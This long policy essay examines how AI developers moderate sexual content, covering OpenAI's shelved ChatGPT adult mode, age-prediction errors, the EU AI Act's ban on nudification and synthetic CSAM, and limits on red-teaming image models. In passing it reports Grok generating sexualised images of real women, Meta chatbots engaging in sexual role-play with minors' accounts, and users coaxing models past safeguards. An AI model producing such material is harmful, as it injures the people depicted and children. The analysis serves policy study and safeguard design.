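Tumblr, a blogging site, used to allow adult content. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store because of CSAM on the site. Tumblr had been comparing uploaded images with a database of known abuse material, but the images that led to the removal were not yet in it. The following month, Tumblr banned most adult content, but told people not to confuse this change with its long-standing prohibition of CSAM.

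I know of no published count of CSAM on Tumblr before and after the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban helped the site catch new abuse images. But in enforcing it, Tumblr's software wrongly flagged many harmless posts, including drawings and photographs of fully dressed people, and users had to appeal to get them back.

In November 2022, Tumblr allowed nudity again but continued to forbid images of sexually explicit acts. This restored a lot of art and photography without requiring the site to judge age or consent in pornography. Tumblr still had to judge age in nude pictures, since a nude photograph of a 17-year-old can be illegal even if nobody in it is having sex.

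## OpenAI's planned adult mode and why it was shelved

OpenAI spent about five months preparing to permit erotica in ChatGPT but stopped before any user could try it. Unlike with Grok, outsiders therefore have no failures to count. But accounts of the project describe what OpenAI found hard about permitting erotica while still enforcing its prohibitions.

### From announcement to indefinite hold

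In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He explained that the company had mitigated "serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could relax its restrictions in most cases (Tangermann, *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*). The post surprised OpenAI's staff and came hours after the company had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

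OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In early March it postponed the launch again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". In mid-March OpenAI reportedly still hoped to launch within a month or so. On March 26 it said it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

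Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that, as of September, OpenAI had set no launch date for adult mode but had not cancelled it, and still restricted erotica. OpenAI announced further enforcement measures in November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Users who try to generate CSAM see a warning that directs them to specialist help, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Both measures would be just as useful if ChatGPT wrote erotica.

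### Permitting erotica while blocking the rest

In March 2026, people familiar with the project told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was struggling to lift its restrictions on erotica while blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic* (Weatherbed, 2026) lists this difficulty among the causes of the delay.

Those who argue for a ban predict this difficulty, but it is unclear from any of the accounts whether refusal training or the filters caused it.

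They also don't describe the problem. The system may have let too many prohibited scenes through, or it may have blocked them only at settings that also blocked a lot of permitted erotica. Both count as enforcement spillover, but the first would be a good reason not to launch, while the second might only make the product disappointing.

OpenAI's public moderation tools have no category for consent, so trouble in that area is easy to believe. Trouble with sexual content about minors is more surprising because OpenAI has had a separate classifier for it since at least 2022. However, the published scores don't measure how well the classifier identifies such content among adult erotica.

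The report is better evidence of causation than the Grok scandal because one company found its prohibitions harder to enforce once it tried to remove its general restriction on adult sexual content. Without figures, however, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company's miss rate was far above an acceptable level or close to an unusually strict one.

### What went wrong in training

The Financial Times reported that, at an earlier stage, OpenAI's engineers found it hard to retrain models to write explicit material reliably after training them to avoid it. According to The Next Web, models trained on datasets with sexual content also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

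Other summaries of the same report differ on where the problem was. Business Today (2026) and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) describe difficulty filtering such material out of the datasets. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) mentions trouble removing references to the two subjects in testing.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Cleaner data should help if the models wrote scenes of incest because the datasets contained them. It would do little if the data were already clean and the models had learned a broader rule than OpenAI intended, as some models did in the experiments on narrow training. The Next Web's account fits both explanations, but the first seems more likely because two of the other three summaries point to the datasets.

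Cleaning a large dataset is hard even with a good filter. If a company collected a million erotic stories, 3% of which contained a prohibited scene, and its filter caught 95% of those, it would still train its model on 1,500 prohibited stories. The company would probably use a similar filter to check what the model writes. Because the model would have learned from the kind of story that the filter tends to miss, the training-data filter and the output filter would fail together more often than if they were independent.

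The report is evidence about the three prohibited categories only by analogy, because bestiality and incest between consenting adults fall outside them and none of the summaries mentions sexual content about minors among the models' outputs. OpenAI says it detects and removes CSAM and other child sexual exploitation material from its training data, so it already had a process for that category. It may have had nothing comparable for the others, because a company that doesn't want its models to write erotica has less need to sort it.

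The Journal and the Financial Times both relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have been the same people, and staff who opposed the project had a reason to stress its problems. The Decoder attributes an acknowledgement of "technical challenges" to OpenAI itself, but NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* attributes it to people familiar with the discussions. When the news agency AFP asked OpenAI about the decision to shelve the mode, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add". Still, the two newspapers' accounts fit together, since a classifier that can't reliably recognise a prohibited scene would make it harder both to clean the data and to check the output.

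### Text without images, voice or video

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with text only. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson called the result smut, not pornography. Tangermann presents the choice as an effort to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform. Weatherbed suggests that the text-only limit could also have made British law easier to deal with, because the Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica.

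Without images, the adult mode could not have produced altered photographs of women like Grok's, or sexual pictures of children. A user could still have asked for a written sexual fantasy about a celebrity or a colleague, but such text usually does less harm than a realistic picture.

Limiting the mode to text helped much less with enforcement in fiction. OpenAI excluded photographs, in which its classifiers had recognised real people and children well, but kept long written scenes, in which consent is hard to judge. A typical missed violation would therefore do less harm, but OpenAI still had to make some of the hardest judgements. This may be why the company reportedly still struggled with moderation despite a fairly cautious design.

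### The age gate and its errors

Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says ChatGPT's app code contained a "Citron Mode" with planned age verification for users 18 and older. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also been rolling out a system that predicts from behaviour whether a user is under 18. The Next Web says OpenAI was relying on this system instead of identity checks, while Business Today wrote that users would probably have to verify their age. If every user had to show a document, errors in the age prediction would matter much less.

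The Journal reported that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would look for erotica. The Financial Times gave an error rate of more than 10%, while The Next Web describes that rate as approximately 10% and applies it to users in general.

These are probably different measures. Axios puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in March 2026. If the system misjudged 10% of them, it made 90 million errors. Only 12 million of those would be minors classed as adults, and the other 78 million would be adults classed as minors, or about one adult in ten. This assumes that both rates describe the same version of the system, which may not be true, but it shows that an overall error rate of 10% could mostly mean adults losing access. Tom's Guide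 mentions adult users who complained of this.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would "never be completely foolproof". If OpenAI requires stronger evidence that someone is an adult, the system will misclassify fewer minors as adults but shut out more adults.

If a minor gets past the age gate and reads a permitted story, the access control has failed, but the story doesn't violate any of the three prohibitions. Role-play in which the minor takes part as themselves is an exception. This exception could have mattered more for OpenAI than for a service that only writes stories, because OpenAI planned to offer erotic chats.

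Age-gate errors can also cause a few extra misses, because requests from minors who get through face a higher miss rate. In the earlier worked example, the service with an age gate missed 176 prohibited conversations a month. Suppose minors made 1,000 of the prohibited requests and the gate let 12% of them through. The miss rate for those 120 requests would be 10% instead of 2%, which adds about ten misses. On these invented figures, a poor age gate weakens enforcement of the three prohibitions much less than a poor category classifier does.

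### What the tests of ChatGPT for Teens add

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger protections for users under 18. Common Sense Media tested the age prediction behind it with accounts registered to adults. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that, over a week, the testers sent 982 prompts with signs of a teenage user, such as references to middle school, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged these ages but did not switch the accounts to the teenage version.

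The result suggests that the age gate still had a serious weakness more than six months after the adult mode's last delay. It can't be treated as an error rate, because many of the prompts came from the same accounts. OpenAI's system also uses signals such as account age and usage patterns, and a week of test prompts may only loosely resemble a real teenager's account.

ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age, which matters for the three prohibited categories. Although the account kept its adult settings, the model had the information it needed to refuse erotic role-play with a 13-year-old. It is unclear whether it would have refused, because The Indian Express does not list erotica among the areas tested. Having the user's age may not be enough, since Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors.

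Putting a user in the right group also helps only if the model then behaves differently. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré that the teenage version was not very different from the earlier ChatGPT in how it alerted parents, acted like a friend or helped with schoolwork (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

### How much of the decision spillover explains

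OpenAI had commercial reasons to permit erotica. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2025) that the company had probably seen strong demand from users. Axios notes that Altman's announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026, OpenAI and people close to it were giving several reasons not to go ahead.

| Reason | Who gave it | Connection with the three prohibited categories |
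|---|---|---|
| Other work mattered to more users | OpenAI | None |
| Too little research on explicit chats and emotional attachment | OpenAI | None |
| Emotional dependence and compulsive use | OpenAI's advisers and staff, through unnamed sources | None |
| Access by minors | OpenAI's advisers and staff, through unnamed sources | Mainly through role-play |
| Risk to reputation for little profit | Investors, through unnamed sources | Partly, through fear of a scandal like Grok's |
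| Trouble blocking non-consensual and child-abuse scenarios | Unnamed sources | Direct |
| Illegal scenarios linked to sexual training data | Unnamed sources | By analogy |

The advisers' main concern was emotional dependence, which is separate from spillover. All eight members of the council opposed the mode in January, and one, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Staff raised a risk closer to spillover. According to NDTV, they warned in internal documents that users might gradually move towards more extreme material, though the documents apparently included no measurement of this. Some of those users might then ask for prohibited material.

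Investors objected partly because of spillover. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's illegal images had alarmed them. OpenAI planned no images, but a newspaper could still have embarrassed the company by publishing a single prohibited story that its model wrote. Some investors also saw "relatively small upside" in the product, according to The Next Web, so even a small risk of failure was a good enough reason to stop.

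OpenAI said it had more important work, and this explanation deserves some weight because the company was also giving up products unrelated to erotica. In the same week, it announced the end of Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, and it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw the decision first as "simply a pure business decision". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive.

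The order of events also suggests that spillover explains the delay better than the final decision. By mid-March, OpenAI knew about its moderation problems and age-prediction errors, and it had heard its advisers' objections two months earlier, yet it reportedly still meant to launch soon. About ten days later, it shelved the mode along with other consumer products. The moderation problems may have made that choice easier by adding cost and risk, but they had not been enough on their own to stop the project.

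OpenAI says it will do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides whether to release such a product. That research could answer the advisers' main objection, but it would not help a classifier determine whether a character consents.

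## What the law rewards and what it allows to be tested

When OpenAI shelved its adult mode in March 2026, the European Union had no rule specifically for AI systems that make sexual images of real people. In May, Euronews (2026) explained that EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency. Since December 2, 2026, a company that offers an image generator in the EU risks a large fine under a new law if its safeguards are too weak. The law does not restrict most adult content, but it may still lead cautious companies to ban all sexual images.

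### The European prohibition

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

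Many capable image models could produce something in these two categories if a user tried hard enough, so the legislators narrowed the ban in a new paragraph, 1a. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

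An app sold for undressing women in photographs falls under the first case. A general-purpose model would normally fall under the second, and only if it meets both of that case's conditions. One bad image therefore doesn't prove a violation. A user, whom the Act calls a deployer, breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, classifiers, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and ways for people to report misuse. Developers already use much the same layers under either kind of rule. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The legislators gave no number for how large a reduction is sufficient.

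A provider can't escape responsibility just because a user tricked the model. Its safeguards have to account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical modification. These probably include cleverly worded prompts but not retraining a downloaded model on new pictures. Once a provider learns that users are getting around a safeguard, it has to fix the problem as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. That is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one whose users have already downloaded copies, as Civitai's had.

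The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will accept comments on them until January 8, 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). A company that launches an adult image service before the guidelines are final has to guess how the authorities will interpret "adequate". Authorities may also disagree with each other about the term. The EU's AI Office generally supervises products like ChatGPT, where one company develops both the model and the product, but an app that another firm builds on the same model would usually come under a national authority.

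### What remains lawful

The prohibition is considerably narrower than a blanket ban, as the table shows for some typical outputs.

| Output | Does the EU prohibition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit story about invented adults | No |
| Realistic nude image of an invented adult | No, if it doesn't depict an identifiable person |
| Realistic nude image of a real adult | Yes, without that person's explicit consent |
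| Realistic image of a real adult in a bikini | No, if it reveals no intimate parts and shows no explicit activity |
| Cartoonish nude of a celebrity | Generally no, because it isn't realistic |
| Sexual image of a child, real or synthetic | Yes |
| Written sexual story about a child | Apparently not, though national criminal law may |

Point (ba) does not mention text. "Similar material" could in theory include it, but the preamble describes realism as a believable depiction of a person's face, voice or body, which a written story doesn't provide. Point (bb) takes its definition from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse that focuses on visual depictions. OpenAI's planned text-only adult mode would therefore have been largely outside the prohibition. If the company had added a voice, explicit audio that imitated a real person would have been prohibited.

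The bikini row is more surprising, because Grok produced large numbers of such pictures only a few months before the law. Most of them would probably still be lawful under point (ba), since the preamble excludes partial nudity where intimate parts stay covered. The legislators also excluded edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the sexual activity shown. Someone could add a humiliating background to an existing nude photograph of a former partner without breaching point (ba), though other laws might apply. A company that bans all nudity would refuse that edit, so its rule would be stricter than the law in at least one case where most people would want it to be.

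In other cases, a blanket ban goes further than almost anyone would want. The preamble protects programs that let shoppers try on clothes and medical uses such as anatomical simulations and mammograms. A filter that blocks every exposed breast would also block a mammogram unless the company made an exception.

In point (ba), "consent" means the real person's agreement to the making of the image. The legislators took no position on whether an invented character consents to a scene, so a company that permits erotica but forbids rape scenes between fictional adults has to enforce that distinction as its own policy. The earlier evidence on classifiers suggests that these scenes may be the hardest of the three categories to recognise, but the EU prohibition gives a company no reason to abandon adult fiction because of that difficulty.

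Under the law, a company could offer nude images of real people who have agreed to them, but the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A user's claim that his wife agrees would not be enough, but an opt-in record like Sora 2's cameo feature might be.

### Why a provider may ban sexual images anyway

Suppose two companies have equally good tools for recognising real people and children. The first trains its image model to produce nude adults, and the second trains its model to refuse all nudity. If users start getting nude deepfakes from the first company's model, the company will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this, since it gave the model the necessary skill and encouraged people to use it. Its defence rests almost entirely on its safeguards being adequate. The second company is still subject to the test, but it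 can argue both that its safeguards are adequate and that such images are rare and hard to reproduce.

The "state of the art" could widen this gap. When Reuters tested requests to sexualise real people in January 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time. An authority might take that as the standard, even though these products also restricted adult content generally. Under the preamble, safeguards have to be reasonable for the specific system, so a permissive company could reply that it should be compared with other services that allow adult images. The final guidelines could settle this by comparing systems on how often they produce prohibited material, regardless of how much lawful material they allow.

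The penalties make guessing wrong expensive. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A company that thinks only about money would permit adult images if:

extra profit > increase in the chance of a fine × size of the fine

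An invented company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €700 million. Suppose adult images would earn it €20 million a year in the EU after the cost of extra safeguards. If allowing them raises the yearly chance of a maximum fine by three percentage points, the expected cost is €21 million a year, more than the images would earn. If the likely fine is only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to rise by about 29 points before the expected cost exceeds the earnings. The company's decision therefore depends heavily on how strict it expects the authorities to be, and it has no past cases under this rule to learn from.

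Officials' public statements suggest that enforcement will be strict. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report, says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that the Commission would not hesitate to hold providers accountable if they did too little. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, told Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, that the aim was to stop such images "at source". Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so a company can't rely on regulators being too busy to notice violations.

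A large company could reduce its legal risk without refusing all sexual images. It could refuse realistic nudity whenever a user uploads a photograph of a real person or names one, and allow it for invented adults. Point (ba) covers only identifiable people, so this rule would remove most of the legal risk under that point, although a user could still describe a real person without naming them.

The same approach helps much less with point (bb), because a synthetic child doesn't have to resemble anyone real. A company that allows nude images of invented adults has to judge apparent age in each one. Preventing child sexual abuse material is therefore a stronger legal argument for banning all sexual images than preventing deepfakes is, while the legal argument for banning written erotica is weak.

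### Where the fines have little force

For a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is €700,000. In the example above, a three-point rise in the chance of that fine would cost it €21,000 a year on average. A website that earns most of its money from sexual images probably won't give them up to save that amount. A firm too large to qualify as small or medium-sized could be fined up to €35 million, even if 7% of its turnover is far less. The fines therefore give the most reason to ban erotica to general-purpose developers, for which it would be a sideline, and the least to small specialist sites.

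Much of the harm seems to occur on those sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The association was often indirect. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifying tool next to their biography or portrait. Other results included old search entries whose content might have been removed or might never have existed.

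The audit doesn't show which models made the eight members' images, so it can't rule out that large developers contributed. But Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They want the EU to apply its ban to the gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties, and the Civitai case supports this, because payment companies changed the site's rules faster than Civitai did. If large developers respond to the law by refusing all erotica, adults lose a lawful service while the sites in the audit continue much as before.

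Laws on removing images have less influence on a developer's choice about adult content. Shultz and colleagues note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. These duties begin once an image is online, so a developer whose chatbot shows its pictures only to the person who asked for them has little to take down, whether or not the chatbot makes adult content. The laws matter more to SpaceXSI, because Grok posted its pictures on X.

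### What a developer may lawfully test

To show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work, a company has to test them. If it bans all sexual images, it can hire people to ask for explicit pictures of invented adults and count how many the model produces. Suppose the testers make 3,000 varied attempts and get nothing. The highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by:

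(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 attempts, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

A company that permits adult images would want to run the same test for sexual images of children, because that is where it now draws the line, but in the United States it can't. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that American law makes it illegal to test models with CSAM, "even simulated", because creating or possessing the material is a crime. A model that failed the test would create that material.

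This restriction matters less for written stories. OpenAI publishes test scores for its language models on sexual content about minors, so it can evidently test written requests to some extent. For images, developers have to use substitutes, and each measures something slightly different.

A company can test the check on the prompt with the image generator switched off. This is likely to make the system look worse than it is, because it ignores the check on the finished image. On OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a company that could measure only the prompt check would have overestimated its failures almost sixfold.

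Another option is to learn from real misuse. OpenAI describes users who upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, and others who try to coax the model into sexual stories about children. The company doesn't have to create these requests, but it sees only the ones it detects. If it has two separate ways of finding them, it can estimate how many it misses:

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

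Suppose a classifier finds 900 requests in a month, an independent manual check finds 100, and 90 of these are the same. The estimated total is 1,000, so the classifier missed about 10%. The estimate will be too low if the cleverest users evade both methods, as they probably do. The manual check also requires people to read private conversations, which OpenAI says its experts do only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

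European law gives testers more freedom. In the preamble to the new prohibition, the European Parliament and Council mention "red-teaming and evaluation activities" among the legitimate uses that point (bb) should not prevent. This protection applies only where national law recognises a "without right" defence, roughly a legal justification for conduct that would otherwise be a crime, so a tester would have to check each country's law. An American company would also have to keep any images produced away from its staff and servers in the United States, so it might need a European partner to run the tests.

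OpenAI supports a bill in New York, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect companies that act responsibly to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate child sexual abuse material. Such a law could reduce the risk of prosecution in New York, but the state can't exempt anyone from federal criminal law. A company that wanted to run full tests on images would also need Congress to change federal law.

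### Whether the testing limits favour a ban

The American restriction favours a blanket ban less clearly than it first seems to. A company with such a ban can test its filter on lawful pictures, but those tests measure only how well it recognises sexual images of adults. The company has to assume that the filter works equally well on sexual images of children, and Thorn has warned that generic filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM. A company that permits adult content has to make a similar assumption. It can test its age classifier on ordinary pictures of children, as OpenAI did for Sora, but it has to assume that the classifier works equally well on sexual ones.

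The ban's assumption is probably safer. Explicit images of adults and of children share many features, and a company can add the age classifier as a second layer. A permissive service depends on age recognition in a setting where nobody has tested it and where the depicted figures closest to age 18 are the hardest to judge. The restriction therefore gives the ban a limited advantage, which is larger for images than for text.

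The legal restriction on testing also hides failures, whether a company bans or permits adult sexual content. A company that bans sexual images may report excellent results on adult prompts and still not know how often its model produces sexual images of children. Not knowing is more dangerous for a permissive company, because it relies more on its age classifier. If lawmakers allowed supervised testing, the results could help either side. They might show that an age classifier is reliable enough to support gated permission, or that even developers with bans have more failures than they thought.

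### The American objection to banning lawful speech

In the United States, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is an obstacle to a law that would respond to these difficulties by requiring AI companies to refuse all erotica. The case concerned a 1996 federal law that banned sexual images that appeared to show minors, even if no child had been involved in making them. The government defended the law partly by arguing that realistic computer images would make it harder to prosecute people who had photographed real children, because prosecutors would struggle to prove which pictures were real.

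The government's argument resembles the one for a blanket ban on erotica. Both would forbid a larger group of material because the worst part is hard to pick out. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. It wrote that the opposite view "turns the First Amendment upside down". Ordinary erotica about adults is further from child abuse than the images in that case were, so a law against all AI erotica would be at least as hard to defend on this ground. Obscene material is an exception, because the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

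The decision doesn't protect every synthetic image. The Court did not rule on a separate provision covering innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, and it noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children. Deepfakes of adults raise a similar concern. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that covers computer images indistinguishable from those of a real minor. This law helps explain why OpenAI regards creating even simulated CSAM for a test as illegal.

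Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in *Ashcroft*, also left the enforcement argument partly open. He thought the government had not shown that defendants were escaping conviction by claiming their pictures were computer-generated, but he accepted that technology might one day make this a real problem. Image generators are now far better than they were in 2002. To revive the argument, a government would still need evidence that it could not enforce the law against the worst images while the others remained legal, and nobody has produced such evidence about adult erotica.

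The First Amendment binds governments, so it does not stop a private company from banning all sexual content in its own product. OpenAI can refuse to write a love scene because it doesn't trust its age classifier, and a user has no constitutional right to compel it. A law that forbids only deepfakes and CSAM but combines heavy penalties with a vague standard for safeguards, as the EU's does, is a harder case. Legislators could truthfully say that they left adult content alone, even if every large company responded by refusing to make it. In the preamble, the EU's legislators defend their restriction on free expression as "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and excludes anything made with consent. That describes point (ba) well, but whether adults can still get lawful images from a large developer will depend more on how the Commission defines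 an adequate safeguard.
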